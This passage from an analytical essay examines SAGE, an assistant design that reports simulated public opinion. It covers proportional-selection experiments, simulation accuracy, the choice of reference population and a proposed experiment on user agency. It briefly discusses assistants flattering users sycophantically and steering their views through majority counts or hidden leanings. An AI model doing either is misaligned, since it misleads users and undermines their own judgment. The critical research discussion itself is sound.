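Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on a political topic and on personal disputes. The political data came from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. In one session, 310 participants, recruited to match the US population, had discussed the 2024 campus protests. The session contained only four questions, so the researchers generated 1,000 related ones. For personal disputes, they used 992 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with simulations of 4,567 of its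 users. They checked the Reddit selections on a subsample of 300 users because the full check was too slow.

Their method produced a proportional selection more often than k-means or random choice did for every number of slots from three to ten, but its success rate fell as the number of slots rose. They suspect this is because more slots entitle smaller groups to representation, and errors in the predicted positions matter more for small groups. Questioning every simulated person before selecting gave a proportional result every time, as it must under their theory.

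These tests measured whether the selected answers represented the other simulated people, not the real ones. Simulations that were wrong about every participant in the same way could still have passed. Using real people as the standard would have been hard in the political test, because the participants had never answered the 1,000 generated questions. The results therefore support the efficient selection method, but they are not evidence that its answers represent Americans.

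The researchers also left the task of combining the selected answers for later work. A model could select ten people fairly and still write a summary that favoured three of them. The researchers warn against using the selection method without accurate simulations, confidence estimates and a suitable interface.

### Popular opinion as advice

Suppose the daughter learns from a SAGE response that seven of the ten people consulted would move her father. She still has to decide whether they are right, since what people think doesn't determine what she ought to do. Milli and colleagues can reply that SAGE is meant to show users the range of views in society so that they can form their own, not to settle the question.

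Whether it achieves this may depend on how the response presents the numbers. Saying "Seven out of ten would move him" encourages her to follow the majority. Giving the same reasons without the count would put less pressure on her, but it would also hide how common each view is. SAGE is meant to disclose how representative its answers are.

An assistant that accurately reports what a population thinks will also report its prejudices. If most people think that daughters, but not sons, should give up work to look after their parents, a faithful response will include that view. SAGE lets the daughter see that this is an opinion and who holds it, whereas an ordinary assistant that learned the same prejudice from its training data might express it as advice.

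### Who belongs in the population

The apparent answer can depend on which population the model consults. Suppose 70% of people over 50 support conscription but only 30% of those aged 18 to 25 do. The reference population could reasonably be the whole electorate, which would make the decision, or the young, who would serve. For the care home, the model might consult people who have cared for a parent, members of the family's religion, or people of the father's age. Facts alone don't determine which of these groups should count.

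Defenders of SAGE can answer that every assistant makes some such choice, and that SAGE lets the user see it and perhaps change it. This is an improvement over an assistant whose leanings nobody can trace. But most users probably won't change the default, so whoever sets it will influence what they read. Those who do change it can pick a population that already agrees with them. A voter who opposes conscription could consult only students and receive an accurate report that most of them agree with him. That report would flatter him as effectively as a sycophantic assistant would, and it would seem to be backed by evidence.

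### Whether simulated people are accurate

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports how well simulations predicted surveys. On questions kept out of the system's development, the simulations were only slightly better than an estimate based on the national figure. About 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for the estimate. The simulations got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases. The errors matter for SAGE, because a user who compares young people's views with old people's relies on those differences.

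Simulations built from long interviews may do better. The same paper cites research in which such simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would predict about 68% correctly. But few countries have thousands of residents who have given such interviews, and a survey answer is easier to predict than the reasons behind it.

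SAGE depends on those reasons, since it asks simulated people for open-ended judgments. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that current simulations turn demographic facts into plausible behaviour without reasoning that anyone can trace. A simulated 60-year-old farmer might support conscription, as the real farmer does, but give a reason that the real farmer would reject. The user would then get an accurate count of supporters but a misleading explanation of why they support it.

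*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) replies to sceptics that research on real people has problems too. Representative samples are expensive and hard to recruit, and people who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree. The comparison is fair, but researchers can check a simulation of a known survey against the real answers, while there may be nothing to check SAGE against when a user asks about something no survey has covered. A simulation based on opinions from 2024 could also keep reporting them after a war has changed people's minds.

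### Evidence on user agency

Milli and colleagues recommend SAGE because they expect it to preserve user agency. Its effect on users therefore matters more than how closely it matches a population. The experiments by Kraiczy and colleagues involved no users, so they could not measure that effect. Reading a range of views might help someone notice a consideration they had missed. But people who would have deferred to an assistant might also defer to a simulated crowd instead, perhaps more readily, because a majority looks less like one adviser's opinion.

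An experiment could compare these possibilities. Researchers could ask voters what they care about, then randomly assign them to read a SAGE response with numbers, the same response without numbers, an ordinary assistant's answer, or nothing. The voters would then say what they had concluded about conscription and why. Researchers could show them the strongest case for the other side to see whether they kept their view. They could also tell some voters that the less popular side had the majority, and reveal at the end that this was false. If people who read the numbers moved towards whichever side seemed more popular, regardless of what they had said they cared about, SAGE would have steered them.
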